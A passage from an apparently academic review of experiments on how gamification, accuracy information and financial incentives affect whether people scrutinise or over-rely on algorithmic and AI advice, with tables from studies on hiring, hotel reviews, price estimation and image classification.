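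"No additional improvement" most naturally means the last of these, which would mean that the two changes partly replace each other. But researchers sometimes use similar words when a test for an interaction (whether one factor's effect depends on the other) finds nothing significant. The true figure could then still be 74% or somewhat higher.

This distinction matters because of the experiment's size. If each of the four groups had about 84 participants, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.43 standard deviations between any two groups. For the same chance of detecting an interaction, the effect of accuracy information would have had to differ by about 0.61 standard deviations between people with and without the game. The experiment could easily have missed a modest multiplying effect, though it is less likely that the two changes strongly reinforced each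 other.

If combining the game with accuracy information really added nothing, this may be because the information alone did everything the game did for good recommendations and also helped with bad ones. A ceiling effect, in which the game already led nearly everyone to check and the information could add few more, seems less plausible. If both worked by getting people to check, they should have improved decisions in the same way, and they did not.

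The elaboration likelihood model predicts instead that accuracy information will matter less when motivation is already high, which is closer to what Eisbach and colleagues found. Testing this explanation properly would require knowing how people given both the game and accuracy information responded to bad recommendations. If they handled bad recommendations as well as people given only accuracy information, they were using the information, but if they followed them as often as people given only the game, they were probably disregarding it.

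These results don't refute the cost-benefit account, because the experiment may not have changed the quantities it depends on. Unlike a bonus, game elements increase the value of a successful check only if players care about them and earn them by being right. A story that makes the task more pleasant doesn't give people more reason to check a recommendation instead of accepting it. Accuracy information can also discourage checking if it shows that the system is better than people thought.

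### Whether people thought harder

Eisbach and colleagues chose the two changes to produce "more deliberate elaboration" of recommendations. The results in their abstract concern how people used the recommendations and how well they decided, so deliberate thought is an inference from those results. It assumes that the game increased motivation and that higher motivation led people to examine the recommendations more closely. A manipulation check, which tests whether a treatment changed what it was meant to change, could support the first assumption, for example by asking players how motivated they felt. To support the second, researchers would need to record behaviour such as the time people took or the documents they opened.

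The inference about accuracy information depends on what participants saw. "Additional information from the AI system" could be a single figure for the whole system, such as "right in 75% of cases". That figure is the same beside every recommendation, so people cannot use it to distinguish good recommendations from bad ones. If they still relied more on the good ones and less on the bad ones, that would be strong evidence that they scrutinised the recommendations.

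But the information could also have differed from case to case. If the system showed 90% confidence for one applicant and 55% for another, participants could follow the high-confidence recommendations and ignore the rest. Provided that the confidence figures were reasonably accurate, participants would then use both kinds of recommendation better without reading any applications. The improvement in discrimination would come from the confidence figures rather than from closer scrutiny of the advice.

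Another study of personnel selection measured scrutiny more directly. Malin, Fleiß and colleagues (2024), in *The application of AI in digital HRM*, gave decision-makers rankings of applicants that supposedly came from an AI system, and recorded how much information each person searched for. People who searched more intensively made better selections, and those who did not search at all made poor ones. This does not prove that searching improved the selections, because diligent people may also be better judges of applicants. But the measure separates scrutiny from reliance, so a researcher who added a game to such a task could see whether players opened more information or merely accepted more recommendations.

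### From a simulated system to a real one

Simulating the AI system lets researchers show everyone the same good and bad recommendations and decide how much following the system will help. In a later example, *Give Me a Choice* (Faas, Bergs and colleagues, 2024), 274 people were asked to oversee a delivery drone. They watched ten 40-second videos, each ending in an emergency such as a low battery or strong wind, and chose an action to prevent a crash. Everyone saw six possible actions, but for most participants the simulated AI system greyed out some of them, leaving one, two or four to choose from. The correct action was always among those left.

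Participants with only one available action therefore could not choose wrongly, and they did better than the others. Faas and colleagues point out that this advantage depends strongly on the system's accuracy. If the system had sometimes greyed out the correct action, the restriction would have forced participants to crash the drone.

Eisbach and colleagues' experiment has a similar problem with its accuracy information. Researchers who invent both the recommendations and the information about them can make the two match perfectly. A company's recruitment software, however, may report high confidence in a wrong assessment of an applicant, or its accuracy figure may come from tests on people unlike those now applying. Accuracy information would then help less, and could make matters worse by leading people to follow wrong recommendations.

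Motivation may also change as people work with a system. In the drone experiment, participants with only one available action felt less autonomous and found the task less meaningful than those with two or more, and these differences grew over the ten emergencies. Among participants who had a real choice, those who felt more autonomous also made more accurate decisions, although doing well may have made them feel autonomous as much as the reverse. Someone who approves an AI system's recommendations every day may gradually lose interest, and the novelty of a game may wear off too, but a short online session cannot show these changes.

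Experience could also help people scrutinise advice. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* reports that recruiters who worked with a lower-quality AI system spent more time on the résumés and learned to work with it better. This effect came mainly from the more experienced recruiters. Participants in a simulated selection task who have never hired anyone have less knowledge to draw on, so extra motivation may help them less than it would help professionals. However, professional experience does not guarantee better scrutiny, since the personnel employees in the CV-screening experiments were as bad as the students at rejecting wrong advice.

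### Game elements and effort in the laboratory

A game that stands in for motivation should make people work harder at other tasks too. In a draft paper, *An Experimental Test of Gaming Incentives*, Banuri, Danková and Keefer (2024) tested this with 362 undergraduates at the University of East Anglia. The students used a key to turn numbers into five-letter words, a dull task that involved no advice. After a compulsory two-minute round, they could stop or continue for up to 13 more rounds, but they didn't know the limit. The number of extra rounds was the main measure of effort.

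Most groups received a fixed £4 however much they did. One of these groups saw only basic feedback, such as the number of words they had decoded. Each of four other groups also had one game element:

- Points: 50 for each correct word, with a multiplier that grew with every consecutive correct word and went back to 1 after a mistake.
- Badges: on-screen awards for reaching a target within a round, starting with bronze for four words and silver for seven.
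- A leaderboard: a private ranking against 75 students from the first day of the experiment.
- A story: a short tale with missing words, which the student filled in by decoding them, with a new tale in each round.

Another group had all four game elements. Two more groups earned 3.6 pence per correct word instead of the fixed sum, one with no game elements and one with all four.

| Pay | Game elements | Students | Average extra rounds |
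|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | None | 43 | 0.88 |
| Fixed | Points | 41 | 1.12 |
| Fixed | Badges | 45 | 1.36 |
| Fixed | Leaderboard | 40 | 1.38 |
| Fixed | Story | 47 | 1.70 |
| Fixed | All four | 51 | 1.90 |
| Per word | None | 55 | 10.45 |
| Per word | All four | 40 | 10.38 |

With fixed pay, all four game elements together more than doubled the number of extra rounds (p = 0.001). The leaderboard and the story on their own had borderline statistically significant effects (p = 0.054 and p = 0.052), while points and badges had no reliable effect. The full set of game elements added only one round, or about two minutes of work, compared with between nine and ten rounds, or about 19 minutes, for pay per word.

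Among students paid per word, game elements made no difference. Banuri and colleagues take this as a sign of diminishing returns, meaning that one source of motivation adds little when another is already strong. That would resemble the personnel selection experiment, which found no additional gain. But they acknowledge that their evidence for a difference between the pay schemes is weak. Game elements added 1.02 rounds under fixed pay and subtracted 0.07 under pay per word, and the gap between these effects could be due to chance (p = 0.19).

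The limit on rounds makes the comparison even harder. Among students paid per word, 60% of those without game elements and 50% of those with them reached the limit, so game elements could not have kept them working longer. A statistical model that accounts for the limit also shows no benefit from game elements under pay per word, but it cannot establish what those students would have done without the limit.

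The extra rounds show how long students persisted, not how carefully they worked. Faas and colleagues, summarising research on work motivation, write that motivation affects what people choose to do, how much effort they put into it and how long they keep it up. Scrutinising advice depends mainly on choice and effort. A recruiter who processes another 20 applications just as superficially has persisted longer without examining any recommendation more closely.

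The story element produced the most extra rounds of any single element, but students who received it decoded slightly fewer words than the baseline group, a difference well within chance. Each round brought a new story, so some students may have stayed to read another one. The points system rewarded care more directly, because a mistake reset the multiplier, but it had the smallest effect on how long students stayed.

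At the end, Banuri and colleagues asked students how interesting and enjoyable the decoding had been. Ratings barely differed between the groups and were only marginally higher among students who had both pay per word and all the game elements. Students with game elements and fixed pay therefore worked longer without reporting that they liked the task more. The questions deliberately referred to the decoding alone, so students could have enjoyed the game around it without reporting it.

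Students with below-average interest in the decoding task continued for longer with the story than without it, while more interested students showed no such difference. With all four game elements together, the effect was instead larger among students who liked the task. These analyses were exploratory and used interest ratings that students gave afterwards, but they suggest that different game designs can motivate different people. The average effect of "gamification" may therefore be a poor guide to who became more careful.

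### Two image-annotation studies

Gamboa, Niayeshnia and colleagues (2026), in *Game On?*, tried gamification with crowdworkers, people who do small online tasks for pay. The workers looked at photographs with a box drawn on them and decided whether each box contained a car or part of one. Each session had five images and paid 10 US cents, and each worker could do up to three. In such research, a game often changes the task as well as the motivation, so Gamboa and colleagues kept the annotation itself the same and added points, badges, a progress bar, some choice about training and the order of the task, and a chance to rate the task.

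They ran an exploratory study with 89 workers and then repeated it with 470. They measured enjoyment with a questionnaire, persistence by the number of sessions and performance by the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed cars and false alarms. The table shows medians.

| | Study 1, plain | Study 1, gamified | Study 2, plain | Study 2, gamified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enjoyment | 5.71 | 6.00 | 5.71 | 5.86 |
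| Sessions completed | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| F1 score | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |

None of the differences was statistically significant. In the small study, women seemed to enjoy the gamified version more and to complete more sessions of it, but these results were not significant after correction for the number of comparisons, and the larger study did not confirm them. Women in the larger study did slightly worse in the gamified version, by 0.14 on the F1 score, and this result remained significant after correction. It deserves little weight until somebody replicates it, because the same comparison went in the opposite direction in the small study.

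The studies left little room for a game to improve results. The median worker completed all three permitted sessions even without a game, and most found the images easy. Gamboa and colleagues note that even the workers they excluded for inconsistent questionnaire answers had a median score of 0.82. A game might do more for a difficult or tedious task, and screening applications could be both. The second study also had 293 workers in the plain version but only 177 in the gamified one, and the paper does not explain this imbalance. If more people abandoned the gamified version or failed its checks, the comparison is between differently selected groups.

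Earlier studies of crowdwork give more reason to worry that games reduce accuracy. Gamboa and colleagues describe an experiment by Walter and colleagues in which workers labelled more three-dimensional objects, but less accurately, when the task was a game. In another, by Carlier and colleagues, workers who outlined objects in images did considerably worse in a game version, apparently because they concentrated on playing. If a game is meant to help people check an algorithm's advice, faster and less careful work would defeat its purpose.

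### A game as a stand-in for motivation

*Gamification is not just fun* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 35 studies with students, in which gamification had a significant overall effect on intrinsic motivation, the wish to do something for its own sake. It also cites an experiment in which points, levels and leaderboards increased people's output but had no significant effect on their intrinsic motivation or sense of competence. Higher output therefore doesn't show that people are more interested in the work, so an experiment on advice needs its own evidence that players were more motivated.

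Game elements can affect performance in other ways. Mekler, Brühlmann and colleagues (2015) theorise that points, levels and leaderboards show people how well they are doing, which makes them feel competent and so increases their intrinsic motivation. In *Gamification Considered Harmful?* (2014), Mekler offers a simpler explanation, that such elements act as progress indicators and guide performance mainly by giving people something to aim for.

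Players can also learn from their score how accurate the algorithmic advice is. Suppose that they gain a point for every correct hiring decision and see their total after each case. A player who follows a recommendation and gains nothing learns that it was wrong. After a dozen cases, players have a fair idea of how often the system errs, and perhaps of the kind of applicant it misjudges. The game has then supplied accuracy information, which Eisbach and colleagues varied separately. If their game gave such feedback, that would help to explain why adding accuracy information brought no further gain.

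Researchers could rule this out by giving people in the plain version the same feedback as the players, or by withholding all scores until the end. Banuri and colleagues took the first approach, giving their baseline group a running count of decoded words. Students in a separate group without any feedback worked about as long as those who saw the count. However, feedback on one's own decoding speed is less useful than feedback on whether an adviser can be trusted.

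The behaviour a game rewards matters as much as the size of the reward. Points for each completed application encourage people to accept recommendations quickly, since checking them takes time. Points for correct decisions encourage checking only if people expect to catch more errors than they introduce. Researchers could report that two experiments both "increased motivation through gamification" even though one encouraged people to scrutinise the advice and the other discouraged it.

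The game in Eisbach and colleagues' personnel selection task may have given people too little reason to look for errors, which could explain why they kept following low-quality recommendations. In Banuri and colleagues' study, game elements kept students working for only two more minutes, compared with 19 for pay per word, and had no measurable effect on crowdworkers. People might respond differently to bad advice if a wrong decision cost them money.

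## Higher stakes and pay for accuracy

Performance-contingent pay depends on how accurate a person's decisions are, so it gives people a direct reason to look for errors. On the cost-benefit account, people should check more when being right is worth more. Researchers have tested this with stakes from ten cents to twenty euros per decision. Money changed what people did in most experiments, but it made them follow the algorithm less in some and more in others.

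### Money and the willingness to say "I don't know"

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 participants. Each participant got six hard questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any of them. Some could also ask an AI model. The researchers picked details that rarely appear in online text, so the model, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always gave a wrong answer.

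In the first two experiments, participants' answers had no consequences. Participants without the AI declined to answer 36% of the questions in one experiment and 44% in the other, while those who could consult it declined 6% and 3%.

The other three experiments added payments for half of the participants, who gained 10 US cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and received nothing for declining. The first explained the payment once, at the start, and asked participants to rate their confidence in each answer. The next dropped the confidence ratings and repeated the payment rule beside every question. The last did the same but showed the AI's answer automatically instead of on request.

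| | No AI, no money | No AI, money | AI, no money | AI, money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Rule explained once (812 people)** | | | | |
| Declined | 17% | 21% | 1% | 2% |
| Correct | 28% | 33% | 10% | 17% |
| **Rule repeated (843 people)** | | | | |
| Declined | 32% | 41% | 2% | 8% |
| Correct | 28% | 27% | 11% | 16% |
| **Rule repeated, automatic advice (853 people)** | | | | |
| Declined | 35% | 39% | 1% | 7% |
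| Correct | 27% | 27% | 7% | 14% |

Money raised the share of correct answers among people with the AI in all three experiments. Compared with people who had the same payment but no AI, it recovered about a third of the correct answers lost through access to the AI. Money had much less effect on people's willingness to decline to answer. It restored only about 15% of the lost "don't knows" when combined with reminders, and had no reliable effect without them. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that money would make people decline more often and that access to the AI would weaken this effect, but the effect did not differ significantly between people with and without the AI in any of the experiments.

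Accuracy improved partly because people asked the AI for advice less often. Paying for accuracy reduced the average number of requests from 5.4 to 4.9 out of six when the payment rule appeared once, and from 5.3 to 4.5 when it appeared beside every question. But payment also doubled the share of correct answers when the advice appeared automatically, so people must also have rejected more of the advice they saw.

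It is less certain that participants examined the advice more closely. Since nearly all of it was wrong, someone who distrusted the AI more would have improved as much as someone who compared each answer with their memory of the film. The experiments also did not record whether participants looked up answers elsewhere. If money had led many of them to use a search engine, it should also have raised the share of correct answers among people without the AI, but it did not in the two experiments with reminders. More probably, people with the AI relied on what they already knew.

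Reluctance to decline questions lost people money. A right answer gained as much as a wrong one lost, and declining lost nothing, so answering paid only if the chance of being right was above 50%. In the experiment that repeated the rule beside each question, people with the AI and money at stake answered about 16% of questions correctly and 76% incorrectly, which works out at a loss of about 36 cents over the six questions. People with money at stake but no AI lost about 3 cents.

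The confidence ratings may explain why money didn't correct this. Higher stakes can make people unwilling to gamble, but the people with the AI did not think they were gambling. On a scale from 0 to 100, their average confidence was 76 without money and 74 with it, compared with 30 and 38 for people without the AI. If a rating of 74 means a 74% chance of being right, answering seems to earn almost 5 cents a question, and a larger bonus would make it seem even more profitable.

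The advice in these experiments was much worse than a good current model would give. When the researchers tested three more advanced models on the questions, all three failed on the hardest one but were often right on the others. No one has tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same degree when the AI is usually right.

### Penalties for misjudging hotel reviews

To see whether money makes people better at telling right advice from wrong, an experiment needs both kinds. Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, asked 302 crowdworkers to decide whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The participants gave an answer, saw the program's verdict and then gave a final answer. Half of the verdicts were wrong. Each participant judged 24 reviews, eight under each of three payment rules:

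- Bonus only: 50 US cents for each correct decision.
- Bonus and penalty: the same 50 cents, but also a loss of 80 cents for each wrong decision.
- Bonus with a time limit: 50 cents for each correct decision made within 30 seconds.

Correcting a wrong decision was worth 50 cents under the first rule and $1.30 with the penalty. If higher stakes improve scrutiny, people should become more willing to correct their mistakes when the advice is right, to keep their right answers when the advice is wrong, or both.

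The penalty did not have that effect. Among participants who saw only a verdict, the rate at which people kept right answers against wrong advice fell by 6%. Among those who also saw a written explanation, it fell by 8%, and the rate at which people corrected their mistakes after right advice fell by 5%. ChatGPT wrote these explanations and could justify either verdict for the same review, so a convincing explanation was no evidence that the verdict was right. A third group, which saw the words that the program associated with genuine or fake reviews, did not show the same declines. In the statistical models, the payment rule did not reliably predict either rate. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the penalty did not bring a large improvement, but weaker evidence that it did harm.

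The penalty does not seem to have made people work longer either, since they averaged about 30 seconds per review with or without it. Haduong and Smith report that the penalty also lowered overall accuracy. The time limit did more harm. Participants hurried, taking about 20 seconds per review although they had 30, and became worse at handling both right and wrong advice.

Haduong and Smith were more optimistic in an earlier version of the paper, where they concluded that people used advice more appropriately when the stakes were higher, without spending significantly more time. They compared two groups of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. One group received full payment, while the other was paid by performance and judged some reviews at high stakes and others at low stakes.

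Even then, the results were mixed. When people saw no explanations, high stakes made them significantly better at using right advice to correct their mistakes. When the program highlighted words, this gain was no longer significant, and in the low-stakes reviews people paid by performance were significantly worse at resisting wrong advice than people on full pay. The discussion in the early version says pressure reduced over-reliance, but the measure that improved was how often people accepted right advice, so the gain was a reduction in under-reliance.

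Several changes probably contributed to the different conclusion. The early experiment with highlighted words had 76 participants, and the researchers rejected about three quarters of submissions for reasons such as failed attention checks or answers written with AI. The revised experiment had many more participants, recruited them from another platform, and tested each of them under every payment rule.

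The comparison also changed. The early version compared pay for performance with full payment, whereas participants in every condition of the revised experiment could earn a bonus for accuracy. The revised experiment therefore measures the added effect of a penalty on people who already have a reason to be accurate. If motivation has diminishing returns, as the decoding experiment with game elements suggested, a penalty might add little even though the first 50 cents had made a difference.

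### Where the extra effort goes

In another experiment, incentives did make people work longer, but mostly before they saw the advice. In *Incentives, Framing, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, Greiner, Grünwald and colleagues (2024) asked almost 1,500 people to estimate prices and gave most of them an algorithm's estimate to use. Participants earned either a fixed sum or an amount that depended on their own accuracy or their performance in a tournament. Both kinds of incentive made people spend longer on the task and rely more on the algorithm.

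Participants estimated the nightly price of ten Airbnb apartments in Vienna. Among people with advice, pay for accuracy added about six seconds per apartment to the first estimate but less than one second to the final one, a difference that could be due to chance. Results were similar in the tournament. People who expected advice also spent almost six seconds less on their first estimate than people who would receive none, and financial incentives roughly offset this. In the photograph experiments described earlier, people may also have put in less effort before an algorithm's advice arrived.

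Pay for accuracy raised the weight of advice by about 0.14 on the first apartment and 0.09 on later ones. The tournament raised it by less, about 0.05 to 0.07. Participants were right to give the advice more weight, because the algorithm, a statistical model trained on about 12,000 Vienna listings, was far better than they were. The best prediction of the true price combined about 85% of the algorithm's estimate with about 5% of the participant's own.

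More reliance should therefore have made the final estimates more accurate, but the improvement was too small to be statistically significant. Participants differed greatly in how accurate their first estimates were and how much weight they gave the advice. When the researchers removed some of this variation in simulations, pay for accuracy did reduce errors in most cases.

The experiment was not designed to compare good advice with bad, so it cannot show whether paying people for accuracy made them better at telling the two apart. Participants' own accounts suggest it did not. When asked afterwards what they had used, people paid for accuracy reported using the algorithm about 8 points more than people on fixed pay, who averaged roughly 47. They did not report making more use of the information about the apartments. They seem to have trusted the algorithm more in general, rather than looking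 for the apartments it had misjudged.

Greiner and colleagues also told some participants that the algorithm incorporated human expertise, in the form of advice from five people who knew the Viennese housing market. This description increased reliance, especially among people on fixed pay, whose weight of advice on the first apartment was about 0.09 higher. Pay for accuracy raised the weight of advice on that apartment by 0.14 when the description did not mention human expertise, but by only about 0.03 when it did. The description and the pay thus partly substituted for each other, much as the game and accuracy information may have done in the personnel selection experiment. On later apartments, the pattern was similar but statistically uncertain.

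### Extra time without extra accuracy

Spending more time on the advice itself does not guarantee better decisions either. *Enhancing Human-AI Collaboration*, Introzzi's doctoral thesis at the University of Milan-Bicocca, reports two experiments with much larger nominal stakes. Participants watched dots move across a screen for half a second, judged their main direction and said how confident they were. They then learned the stakes, saw a computer adviser's judgment and confidence, and gave a final answer. A correct final answer earned €20 and a wrong one cost €10 in high-stakes trials, compared with €1 and €0.50 in low-stakes trials.

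The participants were unusually well informed. Before each block of trials, they saw how accurate and how confident they and the adviser tended to be, and how well each one's confidence predicted correct answers. They also learned the correct answer after every trial. One adviser matched the participant's own abilities, while the other was 20 percentage points more accurate and had better-calibrated confidence.

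In the first experiment, with 44 participants, high and low stakes alternated unpredictably.

| | Low stakes | High stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Time for the final decision | 3.56 seconds | 4.31 seconds |
| Movement towards the advice | 0.412 | 0.416 |
| Correct first answers | 37.0% | 35.7% |
| Correct final answers | 50.0% | 49.6% |
| Confidence in the final answer | 58.0 | 56.0 |

When more was at stake, people thought about their final answer for three quarters of a second longer, or about a fifth more time, and were slightly less confident in it. They shifted their answers towards the advice just as much and were no more accurate.

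Introzzi also compared each final answer with the one a statistical model would have given from the same information. A score of 1 means that the participant gave the advice the ideal weight in that trial. Average scores were 0.673 at low stakes and 0.689 at high stakes, and the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06). If the difference is real, money made people use advice very slightly better, but not enough to produce more correct answers.

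The quality of the adviser mattered much more. Participants moved 0.35 of the way towards the adviser who was as good as they were, and their final accuracy was 45%. They moved 0.49 of the way towards the better adviser, and their final accuracy was 55%. A second experiment, with 55 participants, kept the stakes the same for whole blocks of trials to give people time to adapt. Again, the stakes did not change how far people moved towards the advice. Introzzi concludes from the two experiments that higher stakes tend to lengthen response times without noticeably improving accuracy.

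### Whether costly errors push people towards the algorithm

Higher stakes may make people rely more on advice, including bad advice, instead of checking it more carefully. Someone who fears the consequences of a mistake may trust their own judgment less and follow an adviser that seems more competent. Following a recommendation also lets them share the blame with the adviser. The price-estimation results fit this hypothesis, and Introzzi cites research by Løhre and Halkjelsvik that links high stakes to greater weight on outside advice.

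However, *Incentives, Framing, and Trust in AI*, an earlier account of the price-estimation experiment by Greiner, Grünwald and colleagues, cites two older studies in which financial incentives undermined the benefits of an algorithm. People who could earn more for being right seemed to put effort into their own answers when they would have done better to follow the algorithm.

A framing experiment compared decisions with more and less serious consequences. Aversion to algorithms became more frequent as the consequences became more serious, which lowered people's chances of success in the decisions that mattered most. This contradicts the idea that fear of error drives people to use algorithms. But describing grave consequences differs from paying people for accuracy, because it may lead them to consider who ought to make the decision as well as who would make it more accurately.

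A financial stake raises the value of following whichever is more accurate, the person or the algorithm. It reduced reliance on the film questions, where the AI was nearly always wrong, and increased it on the apartment questions, where the algorithm was far better than the participants. Since both changes were in the right direction, participants may have had a rough sense of how good the advice was and acted on that sense more consistently when they were paid for accuracy. That would improve their overall level of reliance but wouldn't help them identify which recommendations were wrong.

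A change in reliance therefore cannot show whether higher stakes led to more scrutiny. The results would clearly support the rival hypothesis only if higher stakes led people to accept wrong advice more often. The fake-review experiment found some sign of this in the groups that received either no explanation or a written one, but not enough to establish it.

### When higher stakes can help

A bonus for accuracy gives people a reason to check advice only if checking makes them more accurate. People who cannot tell right advice from wrong reject the same share of both. When half of the advice is wrong, as in the fake-review experiment, they reject as much good advice as bad. Checking then does not improve their accuracy, so a bonus of any size gives them no reason to do it.

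A more accurate program gives the same person a reason not to check. Suppose the program is right 80% of the time and they reject 30% of its recommendations roughly at random. In a hundred decisions, they will on average correct 6 wrong recommendations and reject 24 right ones, which leaves them with 18 fewer right decisions than if they had accepted everything. They lose more money this way when the bonus for accuracy is larger.

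Higher stakes can still help if the extra effort leads people to reject wrong advice more often or right advice less often, but people need useful information to examine. The tasks differ greatly in how much they provide. In earlier research, people were about 55% accurate at spotting the fake hotel reviews, which is close to chance, and they probably learn little more by rereading a review. In the thesis experiments, the dots had vanished before the stake and the advice appeared, so participants could think longer about whose judgment to prefer but could not look at the dots again.

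The film questions gave people slightly more basis for judging the AI's answer. They could reject it if they remembered the film, or decline to answer if they didn't. People without the AI answered a little over a quarter of the questions correctly, which indicates how much the participants could know. When paid, people with the AI came closer to that level but stayed well below it.

Research on decisions made without algorithms points to similar limits. Monetary incentives increase the time people spend on a task, but their effect on performance may depend on the person's cognitive ability and the task's complexity, according to Introzzi's summary of two earlier works, one by Camerer and Hogarth and one by Awasthi and Pratt. In the terms of the elaboration likelihood model, money increases people's motivation to think carefully but not their ability to do so.

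People must also suspect that an error is possible. In the film experiments, those who consulted the AI were confident in answers that were mostly wrong. They had little reason to think that checking would help, so they didn't check, although it would have been worthwhile.

Higher stakes should therefore work best when people doubt the advice enough to scrutinise it, can examine the relevant evidence after the advice arrives, and know enough to recognise a mistake. The CV-screening task described earlier meets at least the second condition, so it would test performance-contingent pay better than a task using reviews that nobody can classify.

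### How far small bonuses stand in for real consequences

The amounts in online experiments look trivial beside a misdiagnosis or a wrongful refusal of bail, but their size relative to participants' other pay also matters. Participants in the film experiments received a base payment of £0.30 and could earn another 60 US cents from six right answers. The bonus could therefore more than double their pay, although most people outside the experiment would give such a small sum little thought.

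Large advertised payments can also overstate how much a single decision is worth. In the thesis experiments, participants received the average result of their high-stakes trials plus the average of their low-stakes trials, with total earnings capped at €25, rather than €20 for every correct high-stakes decision. In the first experiment, if half of the 120 trials after the practice-like opening trials had high stakes, a single high-stakes decision changed a participant's earnings by about 50 cents and a low-stakes decision by about two cents. Participants may well have reacted to the advertised €20 anyway, since their response times lengthened, but the experiment provides little evidence about decisions that are actually worth €20.

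Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that their incentives were modest and that larger ones, or a threat to people's reputation, might have had more effect. How noticeable the incentive is may also matter. The same ten cents reliably made people with the AI decline more often when a reminder appeared beside every question, but not when they read the rule once at the start. However, the experiment with reminders also left out the confidence ratings, so the difference may not be due to the reminders alone.

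Real consequences also differ in kind from bonuses. Doctors and judges have to justify their decisions to others and live with any harm they cause, and the effects of that responsibility are hard to predict from the effects of money. Marcoccia and colleagues cite a study by Skitka and colleagues in which holding people accountable for accuracy reduced over-reliance on automated aids. But Haduong and Smith describe a survey of managers by Gazit and colleagues in which the pressure of responsibility overrode logical reasoning and led to less appropriate reliance on AI. The survey asked managers how they would behave rather than observing them, which may explain some of the difference between the two results. Neither result suggests that surgeons respond to the risk of a patient's death in the same way that crowdworkers respond to a possible loss of 80 cents.

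Experiments with small bonuses are therefore better evidence of the direction of an effect than of its size. The film experiments show that even ten cents can lead some people to override bad advice, but not how many would still accept it if they could lose their job over a mistake. Extra effort should help professionals more than crowdworkers, because professionals usually know more about their cases than crowdworkers know about film details. But professionals may already be trying hard, in which case higher stakes would add less effort.

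Most of these payments also rewarded accuracy in general. Ben, the careful checker in the earlier example, made 84 right decisions out of 100, accepting right advice 72 times and rejecting wrong advice 12 times. At ten cents per right decision, he would earn $7.20 for accepting right advice and $1.20 for rejecting wrong advice. He would earn most of his money for decisions he could have made without checking anything, unlike with a bonus for correcting the algorithm.

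## Rewards for correcting the algorithm

*Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 studies in which crowdworkers made decisions with the help of AI. Of these, 52 mentioned a bonus, and bonuses for performance most often depended on accuracy. Two teams have tried rewards more specific than a bonus for general accuracy. One paid people extra for solving cases themselves, and the other paid them to find and correct biased predictions.

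### Why accepting advice is the cheap choice

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, argue that people can rely too much on AI without making any error of reasoning. In their model, a person who receives a recommendation either accepts it or solves the case alone. A right answer earns the same reward either way, and a wrong one costs the same penalty, but solving the case also takes effort. A rational person therefore accepts the advice whenever

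P(AI right) ≥ P(person right) − effort cost / (reward + penalty)

Suppose a right answer earns 6p and a wrong one earns nothing. Someone who solves cases correctly half the time, and would give up 1p to avoid the effort of solving one, will accept any advice with more than a one-in-three chance of being right (0.5 − 1/6), even when their own judgment would be right more often. A larger reward moves this threshold closer to 50%, but it always stays below 50%.

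Holstein and colleagues propose a bonus for solving a case alone and getting it right. The condition then becomes

P(AI right) ≥ P(person right) + (bonus × P(person right) − effort cost) / (reward + penalty)

The bonus exactly offsets the effort when it equals the effort cost divided by the person's chance of being right. In this example, that bonus is 2p. A smaller bonus leaves some over-reliance, and a larger one pays people to ignore advice that is better than their own judgment.

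In the model, people either accept a recommendation unread or set it aside and start from scratch. They cannot check it, although in many jobs checking an answer takes less effort than producing one. The bonus therefore rewards independent work, which only partly overlaps with scrutiny.

### One decision under each scheme

Holstein and colleagues asked 180 people, 60 in each of three groups, to classify distorted photographs into 16 categories. Participants saw each photograph with the AI system's label, its confidence in one of four bands and any bonus on offer. They could accept the label or choose to classify the image themselves, which opened a screen with all 16 categories and no AI label. They had five minutes for 30 images, so time spent on one image could leave them too little time to answer another.

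All three groups could earn up to £1.80 for performance:

- Baseline: 6p for each right answer, however the person reached it.
- Static bonus: 3p for each right answer, plus 3p if the person had chosen to solve the image.
- Dynamic bonus: 3p for each right answer, plus 6p if the person had chosen to solve the image, but only on the 15 images where the AI's confidence was below 50%.

The table shows average earnings in pence, after subtracting the value of effort, for two decisions by the person described above, who is right half the time and values the effort of solving at 1p. It assumes that the AI's confidence is accurate. The last column doesn't count the moment it takes to find the AI's label on the second screen.

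| | Accept | Solve honestly | Choose "solve", then enter the AI's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI 40% confident** | | | |
| Baseline | 2.4 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Static bonus | 1.2 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Dynamic bonus | 1.2 | 3.5 | 3.6 |
| **AI 60% confident** | | | |
| Baseline | 3.6 | 2.0 | 3.6 |
| Static bonus | 1.8 | 2.0 | 3.6 |
| Dynamic bonus | 1.8 | 0.5 | 1.8 |

If this person can only accept the AI's label or solve the image honestly, the baseline leads them to accept both labels, even though their own judgment is better on one image. The static bonus leads them to solve both images, even though the AI is better on the other. Only the dynamic bonus leads them to solve the image on which they are better and accept the AI's label on the other. But both bonuses have a loophole, because a person can choose "solve", copy the AI's label and still be paid if it is right.

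### What the bonuses changed

The AI was right on ten images that people find hard and wrong on ten that people find easy. On the other ten, people and the AI were about equally good.

| | Baseline | Static bonus | Dynamic bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Advice accepted** | | | |
| All images | 51% | 13% | 20% |
| AI better | 73% | 30% | 52% |
| People better | 22% | 15% | 13% |
| Equally good | 49% | 18% | 32% |
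| **Right answers** | | | |
| All images | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| AI better | 81.4% | 84.1% | 87.1% |
| People better | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Equally good | 61.3% | 60.1% | 59.9% |
| **Images completed (of 30)** | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

Acceptance fell sharply under both bonuses, though the overall figures overstate the fall. The overall rate of 13% for the static bonus is lower than the rate for any of the three kinds of image, which is possible because the analysis gave extra weight to people who accepted almost everything or almost nothing. Weighting the three kinds of image equally gives average acceptance rates of about 48%, 21% and 33%.

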